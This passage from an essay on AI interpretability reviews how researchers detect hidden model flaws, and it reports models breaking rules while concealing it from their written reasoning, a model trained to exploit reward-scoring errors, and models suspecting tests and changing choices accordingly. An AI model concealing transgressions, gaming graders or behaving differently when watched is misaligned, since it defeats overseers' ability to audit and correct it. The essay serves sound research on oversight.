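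The study covered very little of the model. In these scenarios, the researchers weakened twenty features, including the random ones, in a single layer. The autoencoder apparently has more than a million features, since one of them is number 1,016,802.

### Unspoken signs in later models

When a model does something destructive, it matters whether it mistook a forbidden action for a permitted one. Clearer instructions might prevent a mistake, but they would do little to stop a model that already has the rule and breaks it anyway. The action often looks the same in both cases.

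Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of that card, interpretability methods regularly found activity associated with rule violation and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of either. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability work indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. This evidence of awareness makes an innocent mistake less likely, and people could not have obtained it from the written reasoning alone.

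A feature labelled "rule violation" might also respond only because the rule appears in the model's input. Probes had found information in speech models that the models did not use correctly, and the same could be true of information found in these features. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, Anthropic partly addressed this by using gradients to select features that influenced the output. The autoencoder again covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

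Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that describes a model's internal activity in words, without depending on a list of features. One network writes the description, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A good reconstruction means that the description has kept much of the information, but people may still misread it. The descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested, even where it almost never wrote about this. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* reports that the descriptions showed this suspicion on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. In ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share, the rate was below 1 percent, which shows that the method does not find suspicion everywhere.

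For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43 percent of them, the investigator linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. This is a good objection, because the 43 percent figure is a reason to distrust the audit if suspicion makes the model behave better, but the audit may be sound if suspicion mostly makes it more talkative. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5, despite its limits, at least estimated the size of the effect.

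### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Nobody knows how many flaws a released model has, so nobody can say what share an audit has found. In a blind auditing exercise, one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to discover it, much as Olah's colleagues once did with image classifiers. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes such an exercise at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. He writes that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools.

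In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described a model that had learned to exploit errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams that examined it discovered this. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

The 75 percent success rate is based on only four teams and one flaw. The exercise suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from inspecting the model and how much from searching its training data. Auditors of a real model also don't know in advance whether it has a flaw.

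### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested their sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting whether a request to Gemma 2, one of the company's smaller language models, had a harmful purpose. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

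The simple method was a linear probe, whose output is a weighted sum of a layer's activity. The measure of success was the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe achieved 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fully separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones even in the training set. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

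Smith and colleagues had expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the examples. To find out why it did not, they trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. The score fell by only 0.002 on new prompts of the familiar kind, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

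The autoencoder did help them find a fault in their data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. They removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect accidental patterns about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison.

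These and other negative results led Smith and colleagues to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They thought the field had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but kept them as a tool for exploring mysterious failures.

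The probe and the autoencoder read the same internal activity, so the result is not evidence against looking inside models. It does show that a more readable method can predict less accurately, since the autoencoder's features come with descriptions and the probe's weights do not. Even the probe predicted only whether the request was harmful. The correct answer stayed "harmful" whether or not the jailbreak worked, so a score of 0.999 does not measure how well the probe predicts when a jailbreak will work on Gemma.

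### The case for continuing

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to look for. The comparison of two versions of Sonnet 4.5 shows how this could work, though the model's own remarks had already suggested the same thing. When researchers then changed the model's behaviour, directions computed by subtracting the activations for some sentences from those for others were also effective, and these required no autoencoder.

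Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for interpretability by citing a failure of ordinary testing. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI discovered the problem only when users reported it. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, says that OpenAI's methods had provided little insight into what training was changing inside the model. The episode is good evidence that behavioural tests can miss problems, but nobody showed that examining the model's internals would have caught this one.

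Anthropic has continued to use autoencoders. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it also tried attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

### The goal for 2027

In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years it would become an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to reveal faults such as a tendency to deceive. He worried that very powerful models might arrive before then.

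Amodei acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. By that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3 percent. Autoencoders can also miss most of the true features while explaining most of the activity, as Korznikov and colleagues found in a test on artificial data. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

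At the end of 2026 the goal looks out of reach for the coming year. It is also hard to check, because that would require an independent list of a model's problems and a record of which ones interpretability had caught beforehand. Several important warnings in 2026 came from models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access to the model. In September Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A month earlier, its *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

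### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Most of the findings about Claude come from Anthropic, the company that sells it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations (Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and METR) would work inside OpenAI to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Goodfire is the interpretability specialist among them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. This suggests that OpenAI saw practical value in the technology, but a possible takeover is also awkward for an independent assessment.

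Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited written reasoning, and review selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can also bring some of their own tools. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. The main question is how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour, so the staff will largely examine tests and transcripts rather than features or circuits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people, who will also study whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its own alignment.

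Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

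The publishing restrictions matter most for judging predictions. An assessor could test its understanding by forecasting how an unreleased model will fail and comparing the forecast with what happens. Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee could learn whether such a forecast was right, but the public could not.
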